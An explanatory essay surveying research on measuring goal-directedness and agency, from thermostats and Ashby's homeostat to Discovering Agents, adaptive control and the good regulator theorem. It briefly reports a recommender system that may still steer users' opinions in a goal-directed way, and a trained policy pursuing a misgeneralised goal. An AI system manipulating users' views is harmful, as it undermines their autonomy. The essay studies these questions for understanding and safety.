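In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by inventing a reward and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible at it. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from the second process, and they train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to estimate this likelihood. In small simulated worlds with ten states, the classifier's most useful clue was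 whether a policy tended to stay in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less. This clue would mislead someone judging a thermostat, which succeeds by keeping the room in the same state.

Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activity of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The classifiers could distinguish versions trained with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) from versions trained with feedback on only one or ten tokens per text. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as a stand-in for rewards that make a system look far ahead. The result shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace in the model's activity, but it doesn't establish that this trace is a goal.

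### Two objections from 2025

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that these methods measure a property of the system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they vary the mouse example until it no longer works.

In one variation there is no cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random are equally good at getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any system goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score in such cases is zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a note that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is less of a problem if the score measures evidence, because behaviour that cannot affect an outcome provides no evidence that the system is trying to bring it about.

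The example does expose a different weakness, the one Scheffler found with the cat at an empty mousehole. Suppose someone unplugs the heater. The thermostat still calls for heat whenever the room is cold, but its score for room temperature drops from 0.69 to 0. Anyone who thinks the thermostat had a goal will probably think it still has that goal but can no longer achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure a system's capabilities and then ask how far it uses them for a task.

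Another difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it might want the cheese now or merely to claim it for later. Similarly, the thermostat's goal might be to keep the room at 20 °C or to keep its sensor at 20 °C. These two goals usually get the same score, but they predict different behaviour when a candle or an oven warms the sensor and not the room.

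Experiments can therefore resolve some of this ambiguity. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they could resolve all of it only if the observer saw everything relevant and could freely design new environments, and if the system pursued its goal optimally and carried it over perfectly to each of them. An observer can come fairly close to these conditions with a thermostat, but according to the paper they are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

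Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious problem when measuring systems that reason about each other, but it hardly affects two thermostats in one room, because an observer can work out their combined behaviour from their fixed rules.

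Rajcic and Søgaard do not expect to find goals by looking inside a system either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. This is weak evidence for a general conclusion, since the networks were tiny and the test used their weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used the activity of a large model. Some systems do keep a target in one readable place, as a digital thermostat does in its memory.

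Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. For AI safety, they prefer observing systems in realistic simulations to measuring the systems' goals.

Abel and colleagues make a broader claim about agency. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue it. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

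Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its own action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. A goal is easy to find for any system, since even a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 °C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C". A fixed rule adapts if adapting means that its output changes with its input, but not if it means that the rule itself changes. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they give no formal proof.

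### Whether relative means arbitrary

The thermostat scores support the first part of that conclusion. In the table, the stuck heater's score rises from 0 to 0.69 when the room is always cold, and also when the observer proposes a different goal. The boundary also affects the score. The thermostat with the unreliable sensor scores 0.37 if the sensor counts as part of it, but 0.69 if the sensor counts as part of the surroundings, because the thermostat then always gives the best command for the reading it receives.

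Although the observer chooses the decision, the goal and the conditions, the score then follows by calculation, so anyone who makes the same choices will get the same result. The coin-tossing heater, for example, never scores above zero, whichever column the observer chooses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds similarly to the worry that goals exist only in interpretation, arguing that a measure of this kind makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals.

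The scores also weaken one of the arguments made by Abel and colleagues, who point out that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. This shows that consistency with a goal is not evidence of goal-directedness, but the objection does not apply to a score based on how well the goal predicts behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome predicts random behaviour, so it always scores zero.

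Some frames are also better than others. An observer who knows what each device does in both cold and warm rooms can work out its score for a room that is always cold, but seeing only a cold room isn't enough to work out the score for a mixed one. The wider range of conditions gives more information, which is a good reason to choose it when predicting what the heater will do in spring. The results for the two boundaries around the unreliable thermostat don't contradict each other, because one measures how well the whole device serves the room and the other measures how well the switch follows its sensor. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, but leave developing this principle to future work.

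Relativity can be less harmless than this. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which differ in their numbers but describe the same facts. Dennett thought the comparison was flawed. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella in broadly similar ways but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and each dismisses the failures as noise. Dennett held that if neither does better over the long run, there is no further fact about which beliefs Ella really has, and choosing between the patterns is "up to the observer". He thought observers could still refute an interpretation, for instance by showing that its defender has to invent ever more far-fetched beliefs to save it.

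A few experiments would settle most disagreements about what a thermostat will do, so it is too simple for much of this to arise. The trained policy that collected shields is a better example. One observer might say that it wants shields, and another that it wants to be safe but overestimates the danger. Both interpretations predict that it will pick up shields where there are no monsters. Their predictions would differ if shields stopped giving protection and the policy could find that out, but other behaviour might not favour either interpretation.

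In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They propose a test based on how a system processes information. Class I systems respond directly to their inputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. Being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

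The test excludes the thermostat, but its classifications still depend on how an observer describes a system. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on-off control. For the self-adjusting controller, the choice of description also affects whether it can count as an agent. The controller changes the factor by which it multiplies the error, so its rule seems to change, which would put it in Class III. But an observer could also treat the factor as a stored value that the controller updates by a fixed procedure. The controller then has memory and a fixed rule, which puts it in Class II, with the systems that cannot be agents. Abel and colleagues described this ambiguity about adaptation.

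Scores based on behaviour avoid that ambiguity because they don't depend on whether the factor counts as part of the rule. But they can fail to distinguish the self-adjusting controller from the plain one. As long as the heater keeps its full power, the two controllers give identical commands and get identical scores. Their commands differ only once the heater has weakened. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing the score under deliberate changes, such as weakening the heater, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already based a definition of an agent on such changes.

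## Whether the system would change its ways if its actions had different effects

One way to test whether a device has a goal is to change what its actions do and see whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. One of the paper's examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would probably choose a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also has a useful effect, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

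This property is called counterfactual adaptation. It concerns what a system would do under conditions that may never arise, so a record of past behaviour cannot establish it. Kenton and colleagues object that the calculation by Orseau and colleagues uses only a system's actual behaviour, and might therefore count the rock as an agent. They add that it is of little use when a system has only two possible actions, as the thermostat does. The new test gives a definite result for the thermostat, because even a very simple policy either changes or does not.

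### A mouse on ice

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

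If it goes left, the chance is 0.30.

The diagram for this example has two rows. The lower row contains the events of a single trial:

direction → position → cheese

Above each event is a mechanism variable, which determines how that event comes about. The mechanism variable for the position is p, the one for the cheese is q, and the one for the direction is the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes p or q, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow in the upper row:

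policy ← slipperiness (p), policy ← placement of the cheese (q)

These arrows point the opposite way from the lower ones because an action's consequences now influence the rule for choosing it. The table shows the policies that a mouse seeking cheese should adopt.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
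| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

The mouse needs a way to find out about the change, so the experimenter repeats the trial many times with the new p or q and observes the mouse's policy only after it has finished learning. Secretly moving the cheese in a single trial would test nothing, because the mouse could not adapt to it.

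Another experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose a machine hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse is standing. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the floor is. If it stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The formal procedure also checks what happens when the mouse's choice has no effect, for example because someone always carries it to the left-hand square. If the mouse still changed its policy when the cheese moved, something other than the effects of its choice would explain the change.

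### Rewiring the heater

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their account it is not an agent. In the heated room, the alteration reverses the sign of the last term:

dT/dt = −(T − Tout)/5 − 6u

Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the room is at 19 °C. The error is one degree, so the controller runs the altered heater at half power. This cools the room by 3 degrees an hour, in addition to the 2.8 degrees an hour lost through the walls. As the error grows, the controller turns the heater up, reaching full power after about eight minutes. The room drops below freezing in less than three hours and approaches −25 °C, where heat leaking in from outside balances the cooling. With the controller switched off, the room would have settled at 5 °C.

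The controller's output changed throughout, but its rule, u = 0.5(20 − T), did not, and the definition depends on this distinction. When the heater lost half its power in the earlier example, the plain controller raised its output to 88%. This does not count as changing a policy, though people might well call it adapting, because the same rule produced both outputs. The target-seeking torpedo does not meet the definition either, because its rule is also fixed. If someone connected its rudder backwards, it would keep following that rule and turn away from every ship. Kenton and colleagues say that their definition may be read as an elaboration of the cybernetic one, but it excludes the machines that cyberneticians favoured as examples.

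The new test also excludes the marble, which rolls off if someone turns the bowl upside down. Nagel's conditions could not exclude the marble without also excluding systems that do have goals. But the new test excludes the marble by putting it in the same class as the thermostat and a heater that is stuck on, so it cannot explain how the three differ.

The result changes if the system includes the people who made the thermostat. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed a different controller, so the thermostat and its creation process together pass the test. The lottery experiment also applies to this larger system. If the occupants wore heated suits and no longer cared about the room's temperature, the designers would have no reason to care how the heater affected it. Comfort is therefore the goal, and the room's temperature is a means to it. The scores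 based on the thermostat's behaviour alone could not show this difference.

Almost any artefact passes the wider test, which includes the device's history. The makers of a heating timer would have set it differently for a different heater, and the makers of a doorstop would have shaped it differently for a different door. A thermostat that came together by accident would still fail, because nobody designed it. The test therefore detects agency in the designers. Whether their goals also belong to the device is a separate question.

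Roman Leventov, in a critique of *Discovering Agents*, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it odd to count a system together with the process that created it as an agent. Ryan Carey, in a comment on the post announcing the work, *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), noted that applying the definition to a physical system requires deciding what its policy is. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

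Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that people would have another reflex had they evolved under other conditions. He therefore attributed the decision behind it to evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant defending its queen probably does not. The thermostat does not qualify either.

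### Policies that have stopped learning

Most trained policies also fail the test. When training ends, developers usually stop adjusting the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does. If the policy's actions later have different effects, it keeps behaving as it did before. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

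The policy that kept collecting shields where there were no monsters seems to fit this description. It would presumably have learned to stop if training had continued there.

Someone who examines only a frozen copy of a policy, and not the training process, can miss goal-directed behaviour. Everitt and others had proposed a way to stop recommender systems from nudging people towards more extreme opinions. The system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks, so that changing those opinions would not improve its score. But developers commonly build such models from past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the click data would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that such a system may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed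 way.

Frozen policies fail this test because they cannot adapt when their actions have different effects, but they may still be capable or harmful under familiar conditions. For example, a policy that has learned to win a game against any opponent can still win after training ends, as long as its moves have the effects they had in training.

### Machines that recover from a reversal

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could cope with a reversed connection. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and currents from each unit moved the other units' magnets. Depending on the settings, the magnets either returned to the centre after a push or swung away faster and faster. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a stepping switch in its unit changed the unit's settings, and it kept stepping until the magnet came back. Each switch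 had 25 positions, with values taken from a table of random numbers, so the four switches offered 390,625 combinations.

In one experiment, Ashby connected a single unit of his homeostat to itself and then reversed the connection, so that its corrections pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet swung out, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. After a second reversal, the switch went through three settings that failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. Ashby also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable when Ashby removed it.

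A thermostat can work in the same way. Suppose a heat pump that can both heat and cool replaces the heater, with u running from −1 to 1. If someone crosses its wires when the room is at 19 °C, the plain controller drives the room towards −25 °C as before. An added switch can correct this by reversing the sign of the command when the room gets 5 degrees away from the set point, and again every ten minutes until the room is back within that range. With the switch, the room cools to 15 °C in half an hour, the command is reversed, and the room recovers to 19.06 °C. This works only if one of the switch's settings is suitable. If the device could only cool, neither setting would hold the room near 20 °C on a cold day, and the switch would keep reversing the command indefinitely.

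The homeostat and this modified thermostat are both agents by the informal definition. The formal procedure is stricter because it requires the policy to stop responding once the system's actions have no effect. If someone disconnected a homeostat unit's output and held its magnet at 60 degrees, the switch would keep stepping even though no setting could help. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure works for agents that always choose the best policy and never change it without a reason, and the homeostat meets neither condition. But many animals also keep trying things when nothing works, so the formal procedure probably excludes too much.

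In the early 1950s, engineers took up adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own rule, for the autopilots of high-performance aircraft. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) quotes a later description of that period as having a "lot of enthusiasm, bad hardware and nonexisting theory". The paper distinguishes controllers that estimate how a system responds from those that adjust without estimating anything. The self-adjusting controller that measures its heater's strength is of the first kind.

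A controller that does not know whether its commands push the error up or down faces a harder problem. The engineer A. Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every system of a certain simple kind without this information, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). Let x be the error, and suppose that it changes according to

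dx/dt = ax + bu

where u is the command and b is its effect. The controller knows neither a nor b, nor even the sign of b. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives the strategy in two short equations:

u = N(k)x  and  dk/dt = x²

N is a function of k, such as k² cos k, that swings between positive and negative values more and more widely as k grows. The number k rises as long as there is an error, and faster when the error is large. While N has the wrong sign, the error tends to grow, so k rises quickly and N soon changes sign. Once N has the right sign and is large enough, the error shrinks to zero, k stops rising, and N stays where it is.

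A short calculation shows why this must work. The rate of change of x² is 2x(ax + bN(k)x), which equals 2(a + bN(k)) dk/dt. Adding up these changes from the starting values x₀ and k₀ gives

x² = x₀² + 2a(k − k₀) + 2b∫N(k)dk

If k grew without limit, the widening swings of N would eventually make the right-hand side negative, whether b is positive or negative. The left-hand side is a square and cannot be negative, so k must level off, which it can do only if the error shrinks to zero.

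For example, let a = 1, so that the error grows if left alone, and start with x = 1, k = 0 and N = k² cos k. If b is 1, the error rises to 2.3 and then falls to zero, and N ends at about −7. If b is −1, the same controller pushes the wrong way for longer, so the error reaches 7.1 before falling to zero, and N ends at about 37.

The error can grow while a controller is finding the right sign. In a flight-control system, the aircraft moves away from its intended path until the command changes direction (*Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems*, 2022). In *Nussbaum Function Based Approach for Tracking Control of Robot Manipulators*, Rahimi Nohooji and Voos (2024) added a Nussbaum function to an ordinary feedback controller for robot arms and tested it in simulations. Another method, extremum seeking, keeps making small changes to the command and measures whether the result improves. If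 the command's effect reverses, the measured relation also reverses, and the controller moves the command the other way.

### One ingredient of agency

It is hard to accept that counterfactual adaptation is all there is to agency, because then Nussbaum's two equations would describe an agent, while a frozen policy that wins at a complicated game would not count as one. Nussbaum's controller can change only the strength and direction of a single command. In the heated room, it would never open a window or buy a second heater, so it would still be near the beginning of Grace's spectrum of thermostats.

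Its ability to adapt is also limited, because it adjusts itself by a fixed rule. Berger and colleagues consider a simpler controller that is given the sign of its effect and raises its gain for as long as there is an error. In one example, an outside push that settles at a constant strength makes the gain rise for ever, even though the error shrinks to zero. The controller cannot change the rule that raises the gain, but engineers can, by making it stop adjusting when the error is within a chosen tolerance.

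Kenton and colleagues offer counterfactual adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something, and say that some other writers mean a much stronger kind of agency that includes planning and self-awareness. Several of the same researchers later treated agency as a matter of degree. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, lists eight dimensions. Four concern adaptation: how fast a system adapts, how well, to how many changes in its surroundings, and to how many changes of goal. The others are the range of actions open to it, how much its actions influence, how coherently it pursues a long-term goal, and whether it preserves itself. The paper ranks a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which puts the thermostat low on the scale rather than outside it.

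Miehling and colleagues instead add a requirement to the definition in "Discovering Agents" and call the result "functional agency". It has three conditions. A system must use information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective. It must have an outcome model, which represents how actions relate to outcomes. When that model changes, the system must adapt its behaviour so that it still does at least as well at its objective. The system may choose how to pursue its objective, but it need not choose the objective itself. The table summarises how they rate five systems.

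| System | Basis for its actions | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Current temperature | None | None |
| Autonomous car | Estimated state of the car and road | Effects of steering and braking | Adjusts to driving conditions |
| Robotic gripper | Estimated position of the object | Effects of its grip and movement | Updates the parameters of its policy |
| Language model | The conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to the conversation |
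| Human | Flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagined alternatives | Reflects on and changes how it learns |

The thermostat meets the first condition but not the other two. The self-adjusting controller arguably meets all three, since it stores an estimate of how strongly the heater warms the room and resets its rule when the estimate changes. Nussbaum's controller and the homeostat are harder to classify. They recover from a reversal that would defeat the thermostat, but neither obviously stores an estimate of what its actions do. The number k is only a running total of past errors. Functional agency seems to exclude both systems because they lack an outcome model, even though they adapt.

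### Learning without changing the weights

The language model in the table adapts although its weights stay the same, which makes the verdict on frozen policies less certain. A simpler system can do the same. Developers could train a policy to run the heat pump in thousands of simulated rooms, half of them with the wires crossed, using the last hour of temperatures and commands as input. A good policy for this task would send a brief heating command, check whether the room got warmer, and reverse its later commands if it didn't. If the developers then froze its weights and someone crossed the wires in a real room, the policy could still reverse its commands within minutes.

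Whether the controller's policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. The complete rule, which turns an hour of readings and commands into the next command, is the same as before, but the rule that currently connects the temperature to the heat pump has reversed. The mouse example suggests one way to decide, by treating the policy as whatever stays fixed during a trial and can change between trials. But the answer then depends on how long a trial lasts, which someone has to choose. The heat-pump policy adapts from one trial to the next if trials last ten minutes, but never changes if a trial lasts all winter.

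The same applies to a language model that controls the heater. If a user writes that the heater now cools the room, the model can stop calling for heat on a cold day. It adapts by predicting what its actions would do, so the "correlations" in the table may underrate it. Unless something stores the information, however, the next conversation will start with the old assumption, so the model passes the test only within a single conversation.

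Leventov makes a similar point about people, who can reflect on a single event and change a policy because of it. The division between slowly changing policies and quickly changing events does not hold for them, or for a language model that can take in a new fact. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring adaptation over different timescales. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur.

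Being told about a change is also easier than discovering it. The definition concerns only what a system would do once it was aware that its actions had different effects, and a language model can become aware by reading a sentence. If nobody mentions the rewiring, the model has to notice that the room gets colder whenever it calls for heat, and work out why. The homeostat recovers from a reversal without being told, though it can't read a sentence.

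## Whether a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates

W. Ross Ashby's homeostat recovered from a reversed connection although it held no obvious record of how its surroundings worked. Twenty-two years after building it, Ashby co-wrote *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which seems to imply that a good controller needs such a record. The paper argues that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates, and concludes that the brain must model its environment. If the argument also covers thermostats, successful control already involves something like belief, and the heated room is closer to being an agent than its failure to adapt to a rewired heater suggests.

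### What the theorem of 1970 proves

Conant and Ashby describe a system in some state S and a regulator that responds with an action R. Together these determine the outcome Z. Regulation succeeds to the extent that outcomes vary little, and the measure of variation is entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes is zero when the same outcome always occurs. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

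Suppose it is always either 5 or −5 °C outside, and a device reads the outdoor temperature. Holding the room at 20 °C takes 50% of the heater's power on the milder days and 83% on the colder ones. A device that always responds with those two settings keeps the room temperature constant, and its action is a function of the weather. Now suppose the room has two identical heaters and the device tosses a coin to decide which one to run. The temperature is just as steady, but the device's action is no longer a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and are equally successful, but call them unnecessarily complex.

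The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a function from states to actions.

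This proof does not require a model in the ordinary sense. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that a regulator could copy its input to its output and would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a device that did the same thing in every state could qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings, and the blog post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. Entropy also does not depend on which outcome occurs, so by that measure a device that kept the room at a steady 5 °C would do as well as one that kept it at 20 °C.

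Conant and Ashby call regulation by error, the kind a thermostat performs, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. A cow's brain contains a centre that works this way, generating more heat when the blood cools. But when icy air blows past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby regard the error-controlled reflex as only a reserve.

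Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator would need a model. Suppose a regulator receives information in two parts, and must store a summary of the first until the second determines which of many tasks it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, and the regulator decides optimally and stores no more than it needs, the summary must be equivalent to a complete set of probabilities for the system's state, given the first part of the information. Unlike a thermostat with only one task, a heating controller that receives a weather report at night, and is told only in the morning whether to warm the house for guests or just keep the pipes from freezing, would have to store a good deal of information about the weather.

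### A model of the weather in one number

The internal model principle, published by the engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in 1976, applies more directly to working controllers. It covers controllers that reduce the error to zero despite a lasting disturbance, even when the engineer's figures for the system are slightly wrong. Such a controller must use feedback and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

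On a 5-degree day, the heated room's proportional controller stops 0.94 degrees short of its set point. An integral term removes the shortfall:

u = 0.5(20 − T) + q  and  dq/dt = 0.5(20 − T)

The stored number q rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. It stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the heater is strong enough for the room temperature to settle, it settles at exactly 20 °C. On a 5-degree day q ends at 0.50, the half power the room needs. When the temperature outside suddenly falls to −5 °C, the room cools by just under half a degree and q climbs towards 0.83. After three hours the room is within 0.03 degrees of 20 °C again.

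The number q is a model in a limited sense. A constant outdoor temperature d obeys dd/dt = 0, and q obeys the same equation when the error is zero. A controller without some such memory could not hold the room at 20 °C from the room's temperature alone. Holding it there takes half power on one day and 83% on another, although the error is zero on both. Something inside the controller must therefore differ between the two days and keep its value while the error is zero.

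Other disturbances need other models. If the outside temperature falls by one degree an hour, q has to keep rising, which it can do only if the room stays about 0.07 degrees too cold. A second integrator removes that error. To cancel a daily cycle of warm afternoons and cold nights, the controller needs a component that would oscillate once every 24 hours without any input.

The table compares three controllers. The weather-based one, the kind Conant and Ashby preferred, reads the outdoor temperature and sets the heater to (20 − Tout)/30, which is exactly the right setting if the heater works properly.

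| Outside (°C) | Heater | Room, weather-based (°C) | Room, proportional (°C) | Room, with integral term (°C) | Stored number q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sound | 20 | 19.06 | 20 | 0.50 |
| −5 | Sound | 20 | 18.44 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Sound | 20 | 18.88 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 11 | At half strength | 15.5 | 18.94 | 20 | 0.60 |

The weather-based controller does worst when the heater weakens, because it measures only the cause of temperature change that its designer thought of. Responding to errors, the supposedly inferior method, compensates for causes that nobody measured.

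The last two rows also show how little q represents. With a sound heater, an engineer could calculate the outdoor temperature from q, since it equals 20 − 30q. But q has the same value on a 2-degree day with a sound heater as on an 11-degree day with a weak one. It gives the size of the correction, but not why the room needs it or whether the heater warms or cools the room. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the error would grow, q would rise with it, and the integral term would cool the room further.

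### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that perform their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict the title of the 1970 paper. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of the claim by redefining "model". It proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, much as McCarthy did with his thermostat, and that these beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive.

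Virgo and colleagues define regulation using a "good set" of states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. They call a collection of joint states of the device and its surroundings a regulating set if it lies inside the good set and the two together never leave the collection once they are in it. A device is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set.

The beliefs come from the regulating set. When the device is in a given internal state, the observer says it believes that its surroundings are in one of the states the regulating set pairs with that internal state. These beliefs specify which states are possible, without assigning them probabilities. They are consistent because the device and its surroundings never leave the regulating set, so any state that is possible given the old belief, the action and the new reading is also possible under the new belief.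 Because the regulating set lies inside the good set, the device always "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

For the controller with the integral term, an observer could choose the regulating set in which the weather is steady, the room is at 20 °C and q matches the weather. Under that choice, the controller believes that it is −1 °C outside when q is 0.7. The plain proportional controller also has beliefs about the weather, because each outdoor temperature corresponds to a different steady reading. A device can therefore have beliefs in this sense without an integrator, even though the internal model principle requires one for zero error.

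Some of these beliefs barely count as beliefs. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, and checks the room once a minute when it is 5 °C outside. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 19.45 and 20.5 °C while the heating is on, and between 19.5 and 20.55 °C while it is off. These ranges are almost identical, so the switch from one belief to the other carries almost no information about the temperature.

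Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as the limiting case. It has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it about the door never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. The bowl around the marble can likewise be attributed a permanent belief that the marble is inside it. A detective is at the other extreme, eliminating suspects as clues come in, so the attributed beliefs track what the detective has learned. Virgo and colleagues accept that the theorem covers all these cases, and say that more work is needed to distinguish trivial models from substantial ones. They also stress that the observer chooses the good set and the regulating set, and that a different choice gives different beliefs.

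Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had set a more demanding standard. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent cannot see the state of the world directly, receives a clue after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. An observer may interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if its internal states correspond to probabilities for the hidden state that change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and its output is always the best action given those probabilities. One machine that qualifies stores a number between 0 and 1, which an observer can read as the probability that the world is in the first of two states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise.

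An on-off thermostat can also meet this standard if it is interpreted as solving a problem in which a warm room earns a reward and heating carries a small penalty. Heating usually warms a cold room and makes no difference to a warm one. The sensor shows whether the room is cold, so the thermostat's belief is certain after each reading, and the best policy is to heat when the room is cold. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the interpretation still fits, because nothing inside the thermostat has changed. Biehl and Virgo accept this consequence. They require the beliefs to be consistent with each other but not correct, and the reward need exist only in the observer's description. The thermostat that fails the test of Kenton and colleagues therefore counts here as a rational agent with a false belief.

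*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a related framework to show that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. The existence of such an interpretation therefore cannot distinguish a thermostat from a detective, or even from a doorstop. How much the beliefs cover and how far they change in response to events matter more.

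### What pursuing many goals requires

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve rather than how an observer might describe it. Their agent acts on whichever of many goals it is given. The simplest goals are to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives, and a goal's depth n is the largest number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

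The theorem concerns the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

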